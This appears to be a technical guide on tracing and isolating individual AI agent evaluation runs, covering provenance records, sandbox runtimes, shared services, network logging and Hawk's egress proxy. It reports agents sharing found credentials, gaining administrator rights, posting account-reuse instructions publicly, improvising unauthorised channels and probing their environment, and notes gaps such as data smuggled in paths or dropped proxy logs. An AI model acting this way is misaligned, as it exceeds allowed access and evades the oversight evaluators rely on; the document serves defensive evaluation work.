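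The same design could work for individual runs. At launch, the broker would issue run 117 a token containing its UUID and attempt number, and the gateway would copy both into its log. On a retry, the broker would issue a new token and cancel the old one.

An agent could still pass its token to another run, much as agents at OpenAI shared the Hugging Face credentials they had found. The receiving server can detect this if it also checks where the request came from. If a request from run 118's sandbox carries run 117's token, the mismatch is evidence worth keeping.

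### What the provenance record contains

A provenance record has to be more specific than the configuration. For example, an evaluator can ask Hawk for "strict" isolation. An ordinary CPU sandbox may then get either a small virtual machine or gVisor, a program that handles the sandbox's requests in place of the host's kernel. The choice depends on a switch that operators can change at any time, so an auditor can't tell from the configuration which one the run had.

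Other settings can change after launch. Inspect lets an operator change limits during a run, and records who changed them, when and why. If a run switches to a fallback model partway through, the log lists both models.

This is how a completed record for run 117 might look, with invented values:

| Field | Value for run 117 | Existing tool or standard that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Eval set 7f3k, sample 117, epoch 3, UUID nQ4v, two attempts | MLflow |
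| Launcher | Analyst A, signed in personally, with access to model B | W3C PROV |
| Model | Model B, 14 September version, in every response; no fallback | OpenTelemetry |
| Prompt | Full system prompt and task text, with a hash of each | ML Metadata |
| Harness | Inspect at commit 5d20, no uncommitted changes | SLSA |
| Images | Sandbox digest 91ab, runner digest c07e | SLSA |
| Packages | List of 212 packages with exact versions | SLSA |
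| Task data | Dataset hash e83f; three input files, each with a hash | ML Metadata |
| Seeds | Sample order 7; none set for the model | MLflow |
| Limits | 2 hours; 3 million tokens, raised from 2 million at 15:10 by Analyst A | MLflow, for the starting values |
| Isolation | Requested "strict"; ran in a virtual machine; one permitted website | None |

A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different one. A container image's *digest* is a hash of this kind. A *commit* is a saved version of a code repository, and its identifier is also a hash. (The codes in the table are abbreviated.)

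Inspect's log already covers much of this. According to UK AISI, it includes the model and its settings, the prompts, the package versions, the limits and the test code's commit. It also records whether the code had uncommitted changes, in which case the commit doesn't fully identify what ran. But it records only a name and location for the dataset, with no hash, and only a type and configuration file for the sandbox, so the image digest is missing unless that file specifies it.

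The model is often the hardest part of a run to identify exactly. A developer testing its own model can hash the weights file, but an outside evaluator usually sees only a name, and the company behind the model may serve a different version under that name next month. The evaluator can at least save the version identifier returned with each response.

The seed for sample order lets an auditor work out the order in which Inspect queued the tasks, but a seed doesn't make the run repeatable, since Bjarnason and colleagues found variation even at temperature 0.

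### Floating sources

A *floating source* is a reference to code whose content can change while the name stays the same. A branch points to the latest commit in a line of work, so it changes whenever someone adds a commit. A tag usually marks one fixed release, but its owner can move it. Only a full 40-character commit identifier always refers to the same content.

When someone submits an eval set, Hawk checks each package in the configuration and flags any code repository without a full commit identifier. Hawk normally ignores package releases less than a week old, but it exempts Inspect and one of its companion packages, so it flags those two if the configuration doesn't give an exact version.

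By default, Hawk starts the job anyway and shows a warning for each floating source. METR notes that the server also logs who launched the job and which sources could change, so there's a record even if the user ignores the warning. An operator can configure Hawk to refuse such jobs. The refusal also applies to resumed jobs, so an eval set that first ran from a branch can't continue until someone submits a configuration with a fixed commit.

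Hawk's check covers only the sources in the configuration, so it misses packages that themselves install something from a branch, as well as code that a task downloads while running. A separate check for custom runner images rejects the tag "latest" but accepts other tags. Outside registries may let image owners move those tags, so a digest is safer.

A full commit identifier fixes the code's content but doesn't prove where the code came from. GitHub can serve a commit through the original repository's address even when the commit exists only in someone else's fork, so its author may have no connection to the project named in the record.

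### What machine-learning tools already offer

Machine-learning teams have long needed to know which data and settings produced a model, and several of their tools can store parts of run 117's record.

Experiment trackers store the settings, results and files from each training run. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists add-ons for two of them, MLflow and Weights & Biases. According to MLflow's guide, it logs Inspect evaluations automatically once the user sets two environment variables. But a "run" in Inspect MLflow's *Tracing Hook* is again a whole invocation with many samples. Docent, a transcript-analysis tool, is closer to what an auditor needs because, according to its maker, Transluce, it turns each Inspect sample into one agent run and keeps the sample number and epoch.

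Trackers generally store whatever the reporting program sends them, so their contents are labels supplied by that program. Trackers that receive data through Inspect's hooks can also have gaps, because when a hook fails, Inspect logs a warning and continues the evaluation.

**Lineage stores** such as Google's ML Metadata record which files went into each step of a pipeline and which came out. If someone finds an error in a dataset, a lineage store can list all the runs that used that dataset. It doesn't track what happens inside a step, though, so if an agent downloads a file partway through, the store won't list that file unless the pipeline reports the download.

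**W3C PROV**, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes the history of things in terms of entities, activities and agents. Its "acted on behalf of" relation suits subagents. For example, a record can state that Subagent A acted on behalf of the main agent, which acted on behalf of Analyst A. PROV has no specific terms for prompts or tool calls, and it provides a format for recording statements but no way to check whether they are true.

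**Build attestations** help people decide whether to trust a record of a file's origins. In-toto defines a format for signed statements about how someone produced a file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what such a statement should contain for software builds, including the builder, settings and dependencies. At SLSA's Build Level 3, the build steps can't access the signing key. An evaluation pipeline could adopt the same rule by keeping its signing key away from the runner, where task code executes.

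These attestations work well for container images and packages. An agent's run differs from a build because the agent chooses some of its inputs as it goes. An attestation could list the inputs at launch and the hash of the final transcript, but it wouldn't describe what the agent did in between. The signature helps show that nobody has altered the attestation since it was signed, which the section on recording discusses.

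OpenTelemetry covers those two hours best. It is an open standard for traces, which are trees of spans that follow an operation from one program to the next. Each program can pass the trace's ID to the next in a web request header. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add standard names for details such as the requested model, the model that answered, the token counts, the tool and the agent.

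The conventions are mainly for monitoring live products, so an evaluator has to add fields for the sample, epoch and attempt. They omit prompts and responses by default because these may contain private information. Many companies also keep only a fraction of their traces to save money. An evaluator who kept 10% would have no trace for about 3,600 of the 4,000 runs. Missing traces are also easy to misread, since an empty timeline in Hawk may mean only that tracing was off.

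No one of these tools is enough for run 117, but they can work together if the same UUID appears in all of them.

### Measuring whether records join to a run

An evaluator can test all this with one figure, the *join rate*:

join rate = records that match exactly one run ÷ all records from the eval set

A record fails to join to a run if it has no run identifier, if its identifier matches no known run, or if it could belong to several runs. Suppose the 4,000 runs make 300 model calls each and produce 1.2 million gateway records. If 60,000 of those records contain only the eval set ID, the join rate is 95%.

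The evaluator should calculate the rate separately for each log. If all 1.2 million gateway records join but none of the 2,000 proxy records do, the combined rate is 99.8%, yet nobody can tell which run contacted which website. A stricter test would count only records that match exactly one attempt, which would expose the problem with run 117's retry.

The join rate doesn't fall when a record was never written, so the evaluator also needs to count how many of the runs that should appear in each log actually do. A false label raises the rate as much as a correct one does. To check the labels, the evaluator can have 300 runs each send a request containing a unique code, then see which run the log lists for each code. If the log lists the right run for all 300, the true error rate is probably below 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

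Wijk and colleagues ran a similar test after the fact and traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an exact action. With only 100 messages, the true share of traceable messages could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. If the records already contain run identifiers, an evaluator can check every record with a database query as soon as the eval set finishes, instead of relying on a sample.

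## Separating runs from one another

Linking each record to exactly one run doesn't show that the runs were independent. Suppose run 118 saves a working solution in a folder that run 117 can also read. Run 117's agent finds the file, submits it and passes. The transcript shows that the agent opened the file but not which run wrote it, and model B gets credit for a repair that another run made.

Sharing can also lower scores. In the OpenAI incident, Wijk and colleagues found agents risking failure on their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. A failure in such a run is poor evidence of what the agent could do alone. Sharing also makes repeated runs less informative. If an evaluator runs a task five times and one agent finds the answer while the other four copy it, the five passes provide only one independent result.

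A run is *isolated* if no other run can change what its agent sees or how well it scores. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation on three axes: tooling (which tools the model has, and whether it can execute code), host (how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs on) and network (what the sandbox can reach). The evaluator picks a setting on each axis to suit the risk. UK AISI provides add-ons for Docker, Kubernetes and, for high-risk evaluations, Proxmox virtual machines.

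METR's *Isolation Levels* describes two levels of sandbox isolation in Hawk. *Standard* is the default unless an operator changes it. At this level, the sandbox is usually an ordinary container, and the task decides its own network access. At *strict*, the containers run without special privileges, behind a kernel boundary, and have only the network access the eval set allows. METR recommends *strict* for every evaluation that can run that way.

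Most tasks run at the strict setting without changes. Hawk refuses tasks that request internet access when the eval set grants none, tasks that add samples while they run, and tests in which a person does the task. It never turns off a control to get a task running, so a completed strict run is evidence that the controls were on.

Both designs mainly limit what a single sandbox can reach. Two tightly confined sandboxes can still affect each other if both can write to the same database, so an auditor has to check every layer for resources that runs share.

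### Files and processes

A container gives each run its own files and its own list of processes. Run 117's agent can't stop run 118's programs, and it can't read run 118's files unless someone has mounted the same folder in both containers.

UK AISI warns that an agent with write access to a single folder on the host can affect later runs. It could rewrite the configuration file there to give future sandboxes more privileges, or plant a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) that causes a later sandbox to expose host files. Inspect therefore blocks writable host folders in Docker sandboxes by default. Task authors can instead mount a folder read-only, copy the inputs into each sandbox or use a storage volume that Docker manages. If they override the block, the provenance record should include that choice.

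The folders that scorers use need the same care. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examined how the scoring code for *SWE-bench Pro*, a set of software repair tasks, separates repeated attempts. Two attempts at one task produced result files with different names but shared a workspace, and a test showed that one attempt could overwrite the other's files. The test did not measure how often this happens.

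*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work over several sessions, had to set aside its first results because an audit found that the agents hadn't been isolated. It now keeps the hidden tests, reference solutions and logs out of the agents' containers. If isolation isn't available, the software records a failure instead of starting the agent. Some runs are lost this way, but the results don't mix isolated runs with unisolated ones that look the same.

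### The kernel boundary

Ordinary containers on one machine share its kernel, so an agent that takes control of the kernel can reach every run there. OpenAI says that in July two agents separately gained administrator rights in the virtual machine that held their sandbox. It now requires virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code.

gVisor is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most of a sandbox's *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the kernel. An exploit written for the host's kernel therefore hits gVisor's code, as Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* explains. The attacker would need a further flaw to get from gVisor to the host.

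A *microVM* is a small virtual machine with few simulated devices, so it starts faster than a full one. Amazon's Firecracker is one program for running microVMs, and Kata Containers uses microVMs to run containers. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* rates microVMs as stronger isolation than gVisor. The platform in *Tracekit Box* (2026) starts a Firecracker microVM for every job and opens only selected channels between it and the host.

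Stronger boundaries break more tasks, and they cost some speed. *Sandlock* (2026) notes that gVisor can cause trouble for build tools that depend on fine details of system calls. The other limits in this table come mainly from Hawk, where a "Nitro Sandbox" is a microVM on Amazon's own virtualisation system:

| Runtime | What each sandbox has to itself | What sandboxes on a machine still share | What may stop working |
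|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Files, processes and network settings | The host's kernel and hardware | Programs that mount disks or create their own sandboxes |
| gVisor | Also a kernel that runs as a program | The host's kernel underneath, and the hardware | Some build tools; GPU tasks in Hawk |
| Nitro Sandbox | Also a full kernel, with fixed processor and memory shares | The virtualisation system and hardware | Chromium's built-in sandbox, 32-bit programs, debuggers that attach to a running program |
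| Kata microVM | Also a full kernel | The virtualisation system and hardware | GPU tasks, ARM and 32-bit programs, transfers above about 8 GiB |

Browser tasks can fail in Nitro Sandboxes, which lack the kernel feature Chromium normally uses to build its own sandbox, so METR suggests running these tasks on gVisor. A task that downloads a large dataset can fail under Kata, because Hawk terminates the microVM once it has moved about 8 GiB in and out. METR advises putting the data in the image beforehand. Kubernetes doesn't record why such a microVM stopped, so an auditor who finds a run that ended abruptly also needs the host machine's logs.

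Hawk has no hardened runtime for tasks that need a GPU. At its strict setting, it rejects these tasks unless the evaluator explicitly makes an exception, in which case it runs the GPU container on the host's kernel. METR recommends compensating by blocking internet access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approvals or using a dedicated machine, which is the only one of these measures that also keeps other runs off the same host.

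Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* supports GPUs under gVisor, but Google Cloud warns that gVisor doesn't protect against every flaw in NVIDIA's drivers. Firecracker leaves out GPU support to save memory and start faster, according to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026).

Auditors should also be careful with an agent's description of its surroundings, since a transcript in which the agent says it has escaped does not prove that it did. Inside gVisor, some sensitive kernel controls that an ordinary container would block appear to be open, but they are simulated, and writing to them never affects the host. METR advises anyone scoring an escape test to check whether the agent reached the host, and to ignore how dangerous the visible controls look.

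### Network rules between runs

Two sandboxes with separate kernels can still exchange messages if the network allows it. Hawk gives each sample its own network rules, tied to a name that only that sample's containers share. A sandbox can connect to containers with that name and to any internet addresses the task permits, but not to another sample's containers.

METR points out that these rules apply to outgoing connections. They stop run 118 from connecting to run 117, but the namespace that contains both sandboxes doesn't itself block connections, so a program elsewhere in the cluster that isn't under the same rules might still reach them. A runner with permission to edit its namespace could also change the rules for its own sandboxes. In the 4,000-run example, one compromised runner could therefore open connections among all the live runs.

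Containers within a sample can normally reach one another. This suits a task with a web server and a database, but it also lets the agent reach a scorer or a hidden test set. METR recommends moving them to a separate container with the network setting "none". The runner can still reach that container through Kubernetes, so scoring works.

Tighter network rules break some cybersecurity exercises. In some strict set-ups, Hawk removes the sandbox's network card and passes traffic between a task's containers through a relay that carries only TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic. Pings fail as a result, and METR advises putting port-scanning tasks in a different eval set.

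The same configuration file can produce different isolation on different platforms. In Hawk, "network_mode: bridge" gives a sandbox internet access and keeps it isolated from other samples. In Docker, the same line connects the container to a bridge network that unrelated containers may also use, so UK AISI advises omitting the line. METR warns that Hawk's guarantees of isolation between samples don't apply to Docker, Modal or other sandbox providers. The provenance record therefore needs to include the sandbox provider as well as the configuration file.

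### Limits on processors and memory

Runs can interfere with each other without exchanging any data. If runs 117 and 118 share a machine and run 118 starts a large build, run 117's programs may slow down so much that the agent hits its two-hour limit. Run 117's transcript would show slow commands and a timeout, and a reader could easily blame the model.

Limits on processor time and memory reduce this interference. One of UK AISI's example configurations limits each container to one processor and half a gigabyte of memory. But a limit doesn't guarantee that a container gets that much, and running too many sandboxes on one machine will slow them all down. Inspect's Docker sandbox therefore limits the number of live sandboxes, by default to twice the number of processors. UK AISI warns that exceeding what the machine can support makes evaluations fail.

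Nitro Sandboxes give each container a fixed resource allocation that it can't exceed even briefly. This makes runs easier to compare, but a task that needs a short burst of extra memory will fail unless its author reserves that memory for the whole run. Many runs usually still share disk bandwidth and the model provider's rate limits. To determine whether the model caused a timeout, an auditor needs records of the machine's load at the time and the delays on model calls.

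### What a finished run leaves behind

Earlier runs can affect later ones through anything they leave behind. *AgenticECO* (2026), which tests agents on chip design, lists places where an agent might find a previous repair: the project folder, the agent's saved memory, the command history and another agent's temporary files. Its evaluation software starts each method in a fresh session and creates new folders for the design tools' output.

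*Scientific Agents* (2026) compared system prompts on scientific tasks, running the agents in containers on Modal, a cloud service. When Modal reused a container, the set-up cleared only the main working folder, leaving temporary files, the administrator's home folder and installed packages in place. The researchers found two cases of an agent listing the contents of folders, and no sign that any agent had read another run's results. But they hadn't logged container identifiers, so they couldn't tell which runs had used the same container. They recommend a fresh sandbox for every run.

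Evaluators can use Modal without reusing containers. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes*, an add-on for Inspect, creates a new Modal sandbox for each sample and terminates it when the sample finishes.

On its own cluster, Hawk creates a new pod, disk, address resolver and set of network rules for every attempt at a sample, then destroys them. It rejects any task that specifies a shutdown period of more than 30 seconds. Inspect also removes its Docker containers at the end of a test, but they can remain if someone interrupts the cleanup or keeps them for debugging. Recording when each sandbox closed and whether its removal succeeded would reveal any left behind.

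Published benchmarks don't always explain what they reset. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (2026) reviewed the papers and documentation of several benchmarks and found clear evidence for some. For example, a separate review reports that τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service, resets its database between runs. For another benchmark, the sources mention secure virtual machines but don't fully describe what the software restores between attempts or what happens to background programs when time runs out. A program that keeps running past the time limit could change files while the scorer reads them.

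### Shared services

Runs can still affect each other through a shared service even when all the layers so far work correctly. The agents at OpenAI did this through a package server. Network rules don't prevent this, because each sandbox is allowed to use the service.

Package caches are a particular risk because reading from them can also change them. If a run requests a package that isn't there, the cache typically fetches and stores a copy, which other runs may notice. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents at OpenAI first realised they weren't alone when one of them saw the paths other users had fetched. An image registry is a greater risk if runs can write to it, since one run could change the software that another starts with.

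A model gateway can leak information even when nobody can write to it. In UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to find out where it was running. The agent's only outside network access was through proxies for calling language models. A single request to list the available models returned more than a thousand names, which the agent used to reconstruct a timeline of the institute's research. Hawk avoids this leak by keeping the gateway's address and credentials out of the sandbox. With this setup, a coding agent designed to call its model directly needs some kind of relay.

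Parallel runs can affect each other through the database when they share one copy of an application. WebArena tests agents on realistic websites, and BrowserGym is software for running such tests. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* found that BrowserGym gives each session its own browser context but connects them all to the same website and accounts. Anything one session saves on the site might be visible to the next. BrowserGym restricts which tasks can run at the same time, which reduces the risk but doesn't create separate databases.

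A scorer can also contaminate the environment. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) traced wrong scores to a benchmark that loaded the reference solution into its database during scoring. The benchmark's own score was correct because it had saved a fingerprint of the agent's work before loading the solution. The researchers' software then rescored the session from the database, which now held the reference solution. The error affected some agents more than others and changed the order at the top of the ranking. Here the leftover data came from the same run's scoring, but a database passed from one run to the next could cause the same kind of error.

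Sandboxed agents can still affect one another's runs if they have access to the public internet. In the July cybersecurity test that led to unauthorised actions, UK AISI ran its agents in virtual-machine sandboxes and allowed them to use the internet. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to work with others on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox.

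The remedies differ mainly in how much convenience they give up:

| Remedy | Suitable for | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No service: put everything in the image before launch | Tasks with known software and data | Images get larger, and the evaluation can't measure how well an agent finds and installs software |
| A read-only mirror, filled before launch | Packages, images and reference documents | Installation fails if a package is missing, and someone has to keep the mirror up to date |
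| A separate instance for each run | Databases, websites and scorers | 500 live runs need 500 copies |
| A separate namespace and credential for each run | Storage and services too large to copy | One flaw in the service's access controls can expose every run |

A mirror separates runs only if its contents are fixed in advance, because one that fetches missing packages on request is just an ordinary cache. A namespace is the weakest of these separations because it relies on the service to keep its users apart, which OpenAI's package server was never designed to do. If a task doesn't need a service, removing the service is safest. OpenAI now isolates, restricts or replaces any service that high-risk runs can still reach.

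None of this works for a public website, since an evaluator can't give every run its own copy of a site like GitHub. The options are to simulate the site, allow only read requests to it, or accept that the runs aren't isolated and record that.

### Testing separation with markers

An evaluator can test whether runs are actually separate by leaving harmless data in one run and searching for it in the others. Reading the settings only shows how the designer intended to separate them. METR says that Hawk doesn't yet test for sandbox escapes automatically before a run, and advises users to read the final network settings before a sensitive evaluation.

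The test can use the normal pipeline, with a script in place of the agent:

1. Each run creates a marker from a common prefix and its own UUID, such as "crossrun-test-nQ4v".
2. The script writes the marker everywhere an agent could: temporary folders, home folders, caches, databases and the scorer's workspace. It also requests a nonexistent package with the marker as its name.
3. It searches everything it can read for the prefix. This includes file names, folder listings, running programs and error messages, as well as the contents of files.
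4. Other runs repeat the search later, after the first ones have finished.
5. Each run reports any marker that isn't its own, along with the machine, container and time.

All the markers have the same prefix, so one search of run 117 checks for markers from the other 3,999 runs. The search needs to include file and folder names as well as file contents, because searching contents alone would have missed the messages that agents at OpenAI put in folder names.

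The test also needs a deliberate leak, in which the evaluator gives two runs a common folder and checks that the script finds the marker there. Otherwise, finding no leaks might only mean that the search is broken. Some runs must also use the same machine at the same time, and others must use it one after another, because twenty runs on separate machines would never reveal a common temporary folder.

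Most leaks depend on the configuration, so they affect either every run with that configuration or none. Testing ten different paths once each therefore finds more leaks than testing one path ten times. An evaluator should repeat the tests whenever the platform, the sandbox provider or a service changes.

A scripted test checks only the paths between runs that its author thought of. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* combined its tests with a review of the source code, which turned up more possible paths. Another approach is to have an agent look for other agents running alongside it. UK AISI's researchers tightened their sandbox after each round with OpenClaw, and the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information. Neither method would reliably detect agents that signal to each other by slowing down a shared processor, because this leaves no marker to find.

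### Isolation and attribution

Isolation keeps runs from affecting each other, while attribution identifies the run behind an action. A pipeline can have one without the other:

| | An auditor can tell which run acted | An auditor can't tell which run acted |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs can't affect each other** | Hawk runs at strict that may only read one website, each through its own logging proxy | Hawk runs at standard that may only read one website, all through the same public address and with no proxy log |
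| **Runs can affect each other** | AISI's runs on GitHub, where the transcripts showed which agents had left and reused accounts | *Scientific Agents*, where runs reused containers and nobody logged the container identifiers |

Tracing what each run did and keeping runs from affecting one another can require different repairs. Adding identifiers to a shared database lets an auditor trace a copied answer to its source, but the copied answer still inflates the score. Moving every run to its own microVM protects its score from other runs on the same machine, but an auditor still can't tell which run contacted a website through a shared address.

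Attribution is easier to recover afterwards than independence, provided that the records exist. Investigators can match messages to transcripts weeks later, as they did at OpenAI. If one run has influenced another, the evaluator has to discard the affected scores or run the tasks again, because the two runs can no longer be made independent.

### Agents that are meant to communicate

When an evaluation tests how well agents work together, the boundary has to go around the team. For run 117 and its two subagents, that boundary is the run itself. When an evaluation brings together agents from separate runs, for example to negotiate, every record needs a group identifier, and the auditor has to examine the group as a whole.

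The agents also need a recorded channel that the evaluator has declared in advance. A trusted program outside the sandboxes can carry the messages and store the sender, recipient, time and full text of each one. METR notes that Hawk's runner can support such a relay, because the runner can reach containers that can't reach each other. If Subagent B suddenly changes its approach at 15:20, the auditor can find the message that B received at 15:19, see that Subagent A sent it, and read A's transcript to find out where the idea came from.

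A direct network link between the agents is simpler than a relay and often more realistic. Hawk can connect containers within one sample and keep them off the internet. But the transcript doesn't include the text of messages sent over the link, so the evaluator has to add a logging server. A relay is designed to record everything, but it adds some delay, and agents used to working in a common folder have to send their files as attachments.

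Agents in the same sandbox can communicate through files, since one can leave notes that another reads. If each agent has its own user account, a file's owner shows which agent created it, unless an agent has administrator rights and can change the owner. Separate sandboxes are safer when evaluators need to know which agent did what.

Agents given an official channel may still use others. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work through a collaboration tool. When it reviewed past training, it found rare cases of agents improvising other channels even when the tool was switched off, and it believes they had generalised from their training with the tool. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

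The evaluator therefore has to close the other routes and run the marker test between teams as well. The evaluator can also check the transcripts. If an agent uses a password or an answer that it couldn't have worked out itself and that doesn't appear in its prompts, tool results or recorded messages, either the record is incomplete or the agent has another channel.

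## Accounting for each run's network traffic

A website owner's complaint usually identifies the organisation that ran an evaluation but not the specific run, because many sandboxes share one public address. According to METR, sandboxes on Hawk's Kubernetes clusters share the address of the gateway that carries all outbound traffic. To find the run, an auditor needs records that the organisation made during the run.

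### How runs come to share an address

Every message on the internet has a source address and a destination address. Public addresses are scarce in IPv4, the older addressing system, so organisations give their internal machines private addresses that work only inside their own network. At the network's edge, a *network address translator* (NAT) replaces the private source address of each outgoing message with a public one.

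The translator returns replies to the right sandbox by using *ports*, numbers from 0 to 65,535 that distinguish the connections at one address. Suppose run 117's sandbox has the private address 10.0.8.23 and opens a connection from port 50,112. The translator changes the source to the organisation's public address and port 41,822, and records the original and new addresses and ports in a table entry. When a reply arrives for port 41,822, the translator uses this entry to forward it to the sandbox. The translator deletes the entry when the connection ends, and another sandbox can then use port 41,822. After that, only a log can show which sandbox had the port at a given time.

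### What internet providers learned about logging

Many internet providers have the same problem because they put a large number of customers behind one public address. Perreault, Yamagata and colleagues (2013), in *Common Requirements for Carrier-Grade NATs (CGNs)*, list what an address translator needs to log for each new table entry so that the provider can trace abuse: the transport protocol, the customer, the external address, the external port and the time. They advise against logging destinations, because this creates a record of every site a customer visits and is unnecessary if the receiving server has logged the source port. Durand (2011), in *Internet-Facing Server Logging*, recommends that servers log the source port, the protocol and a timestamp accurate to the second.

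According to *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations*, a draft internet standards document, many servers don't routinely log source ports, which makes it increasingly difficult for police to identify suspects. An evaluator should therefore log destinations too, because they can narrow the search for the responsible run when a complaint lacks the source port. The privacy objection to logging destinations is also much weaker for an agent's traffic than for a household's.

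The main problem for providers is the volume of logs. In *Deterministic Address Mapping to Reduce Logging in Carrier-Grade NAT Deployments*, Donley, Grundemann and colleagues (2014) measured log messages of about 150 bytes. Several US operators reported that an average household opens about 33,000 connections a day. This comes to 5 MB per household per day, or 150 TB a month for a provider with a million customers. In *NATx4 Log Reduction*, Tsou (2016) cites a test with 20,000 customers that produced 42.5 TB in 60 days. That is about seven times as much per customer, so log volume varies a lot between networks.

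An evaluator's logs would be far smaller. If the 4,000 runs in the example each opened connections at a household's rate for two hours, they would open 11 million connections and produce 1.65 GB of log messages, about 2% of the size of their transcripts.

Providers can reduce log volume by giving each customer a block of ports and logging only the assignment. In the test that Tsou cites, this cut the log from 42.5 TB to 40.6 GB. Donley and colleagues go further and assign the blocks by a fixed formula. In their example, 14 customers share one public address, and one of them always has ports 1,024 to 5,055. If someone reports abuse from port 2,001, the provider can identify that customer without any connection log.

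Fixed port blocks suit sandboxes less well. With 500 live sandboxes behind one address, each would get 129 ports, and a port-scanning task could use them all in seconds. Sandboxes also start and stop, so the evaluator would still have to record which one had which block and when. For an eval set of this size, logging every connection is simpler.

### Tracing one request to run 117

At 14:10, run 117's first attempt sent a request to an outside website. Suppose the site's owner complains and gives the time (14:10:07 UTC), the public address and the source port, 41,822. The auditor can trace the request in three steps:

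1. The translation log shows that port 41,822 belonged to the private address 10.0.8.23 at that time.
2. The cluster's records show that sandbox pod p1 had that private address.
3. The run's own record shows that p1 was the sandbox for the first attempt of run nQ4v, which is run 117.

Each step depends on particular fields:

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Accurate time | The port or the private address may have belonged to another run a few minutes earlier or later |
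| Source port | Every run that contacted the site around that time remains a candidate |
| Transport protocol | TCP and UDP, the two main protocols, number their ports separately, so two runs can have port 41,822 at once |
| Destination | Nothing narrows the list if the complaint lacks the port |
| Private address | The auditor can't get from the public address to a sandbox |
| Pod UID and run identifier | The private address leads to every sandbox that had it that day |

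Perreault and colleagues recommend that a translator wait 120 seconds before reusing a port, but they allow immediate reuse for TCP if the translator tracks each connection. If a port is reused immediately and the site's clock is off by a minute, the trace could lead to the wrong run.

In many Kubernetes clusters, the machine that hosts the sandbox also replaces the sandbox's address with its own before the traffic reaches the gateway. The auditor then needs a log from that machine too. Without it, step 1 identifies only a machine with dozens of sandboxes. A proxy has a similar effect because the translation log leads only to the proxy. This is enough to identify the run if it has its own proxy, as some runs in Hawk do. If several runs share a proxy, the auditor needs the proxy's log to identify the run.

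If the complaint lacks the port, the auditor has to search by destination and time. Perhaps only three of the 500 live runs contacted that site within the same few seconds, and their transcripts may show which one sent the request. The destination address helps less if a hosting service puts thousands of sites behind it, so the auditor then needs a log that includes the site's name.

### Where to record traffic

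A pipeline can record traffic at several points, and each one misses something:

| Recording point | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookups | The site names that programs asked to convert into addresses | Connections made directly to an address, whether a connection followed a lookup, and how much data moved |
| Flow log | Addresses, ports, times, packets and bytes for each connection | The site's name, the page and the content |
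| Proxy that reads requests | The site, method, path and result of each request | Programs that don't use the proxy, and protocols it can't read |
| Proxy that only counts bytes | The host, port and bytes of each connection | What the program requested or sent |
| Model gateway | Model calls, with token counts and sizes | Everything that a sandbox sends elsewhere |

Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that only forwards it can record the destination and amount of data, but not the URL path. To read requests, a proxy has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, which works only if the programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's certificate.

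Flow logs are a good check on the other records because they record a connection regardless of how the program made it. According to METR, Hawk doesn't set them up, so operators have to enable them separately. METR enables them for its own staging and production systems, and the section on retention covers how long it keeps them.

### Hawk's egress proxy

A Hawk sandbox starts with no internet access. It can reach only the cluster's name-lookup service and the other containers in its own sample. At the strict setting, the evaluator can list the outside sites a sandbox may use, and Hawk starts a proxy outside the sandbox to control and record that access. Each run gets its own proxy, which takes some computing power. Hawk starts these proxies on deployments that offer gVisor or Nitro Sandboxes, unless the operator has switched the feature off. Kata's two restricted networks use a separate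 proxy.

Suppose run 117's agent downloads a page from its permitted website. The request goes through these steps:

1. The program reads the proxy's location from its environment settings and sends the request there.
2. The proxy decrypts the request with a certificate that Hawk has told the sandbox's programs to trust. It also converts different spellings of the same path into one standard form, so that an agent can't avoid a rule by respelling the path.
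3. The proxy compares the request with the evaluator's rules in order. The first rule that matches decides whether the request may go ahead.
4. The proxy looks up the site's address. It refuses to connect if the address is private or reserved, so an outside name can't lead back into the cluster.
5. The proxy writes a line to its log. If it can't write the line yet, the request waits. If the write fails, the program gets an error and the request goes no further.
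6. The proxy opens its own encrypted connection to the site and sends the request.

The log records the method, host, path, status code and matching rule for each request. Every line also includes the run's UUID, so the auditor can find run 117's requests with one search, without going through the translation log.

For a named site, the standard rule permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, with at most one byte of content. Programs normally use these methods to fetch information, and use others, such as POST, to send it. An agent can also send GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket the POST requests that git needs for downloads, so it can copy a repository but can't upload changes to it. If a task needs anything else, the evaluator has to write a rule that names the host, and can limit the rule to certain methods and paths.

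These limits make uploads harder but don't prevent them. METR points out that a path, query or header can carry data out, and that the rule doesn't control what a site does when it receives a GET request. An auditor can check the logged paths for smuggled data, but the log doesn't include headers.

A rule can also include a credential, such as an access token for a private repository. The proxy adds the token to matching HTTPS requests, so the sandbox never receives it and the agent can't pass it on. Anthropic suggests a similar arrangement in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. The proxies' logs distinguish runs even when they use the same token. If a page on the site repeats a request's headers in its reply, the agent could still read the token there, so METR tells evaluators to name the paths that may carry the credential.

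### What the proxy's log can miss

METR describes the log as best effort, meaning that it can lose records. Holding a request until the proxy has written its log line ensures only that the line leaves the proxy. A separate archive collects the lines and drops the oldest ones when its buffer overflows, so an agent that sends enough requests could make the archive drop the record of an earlier one.

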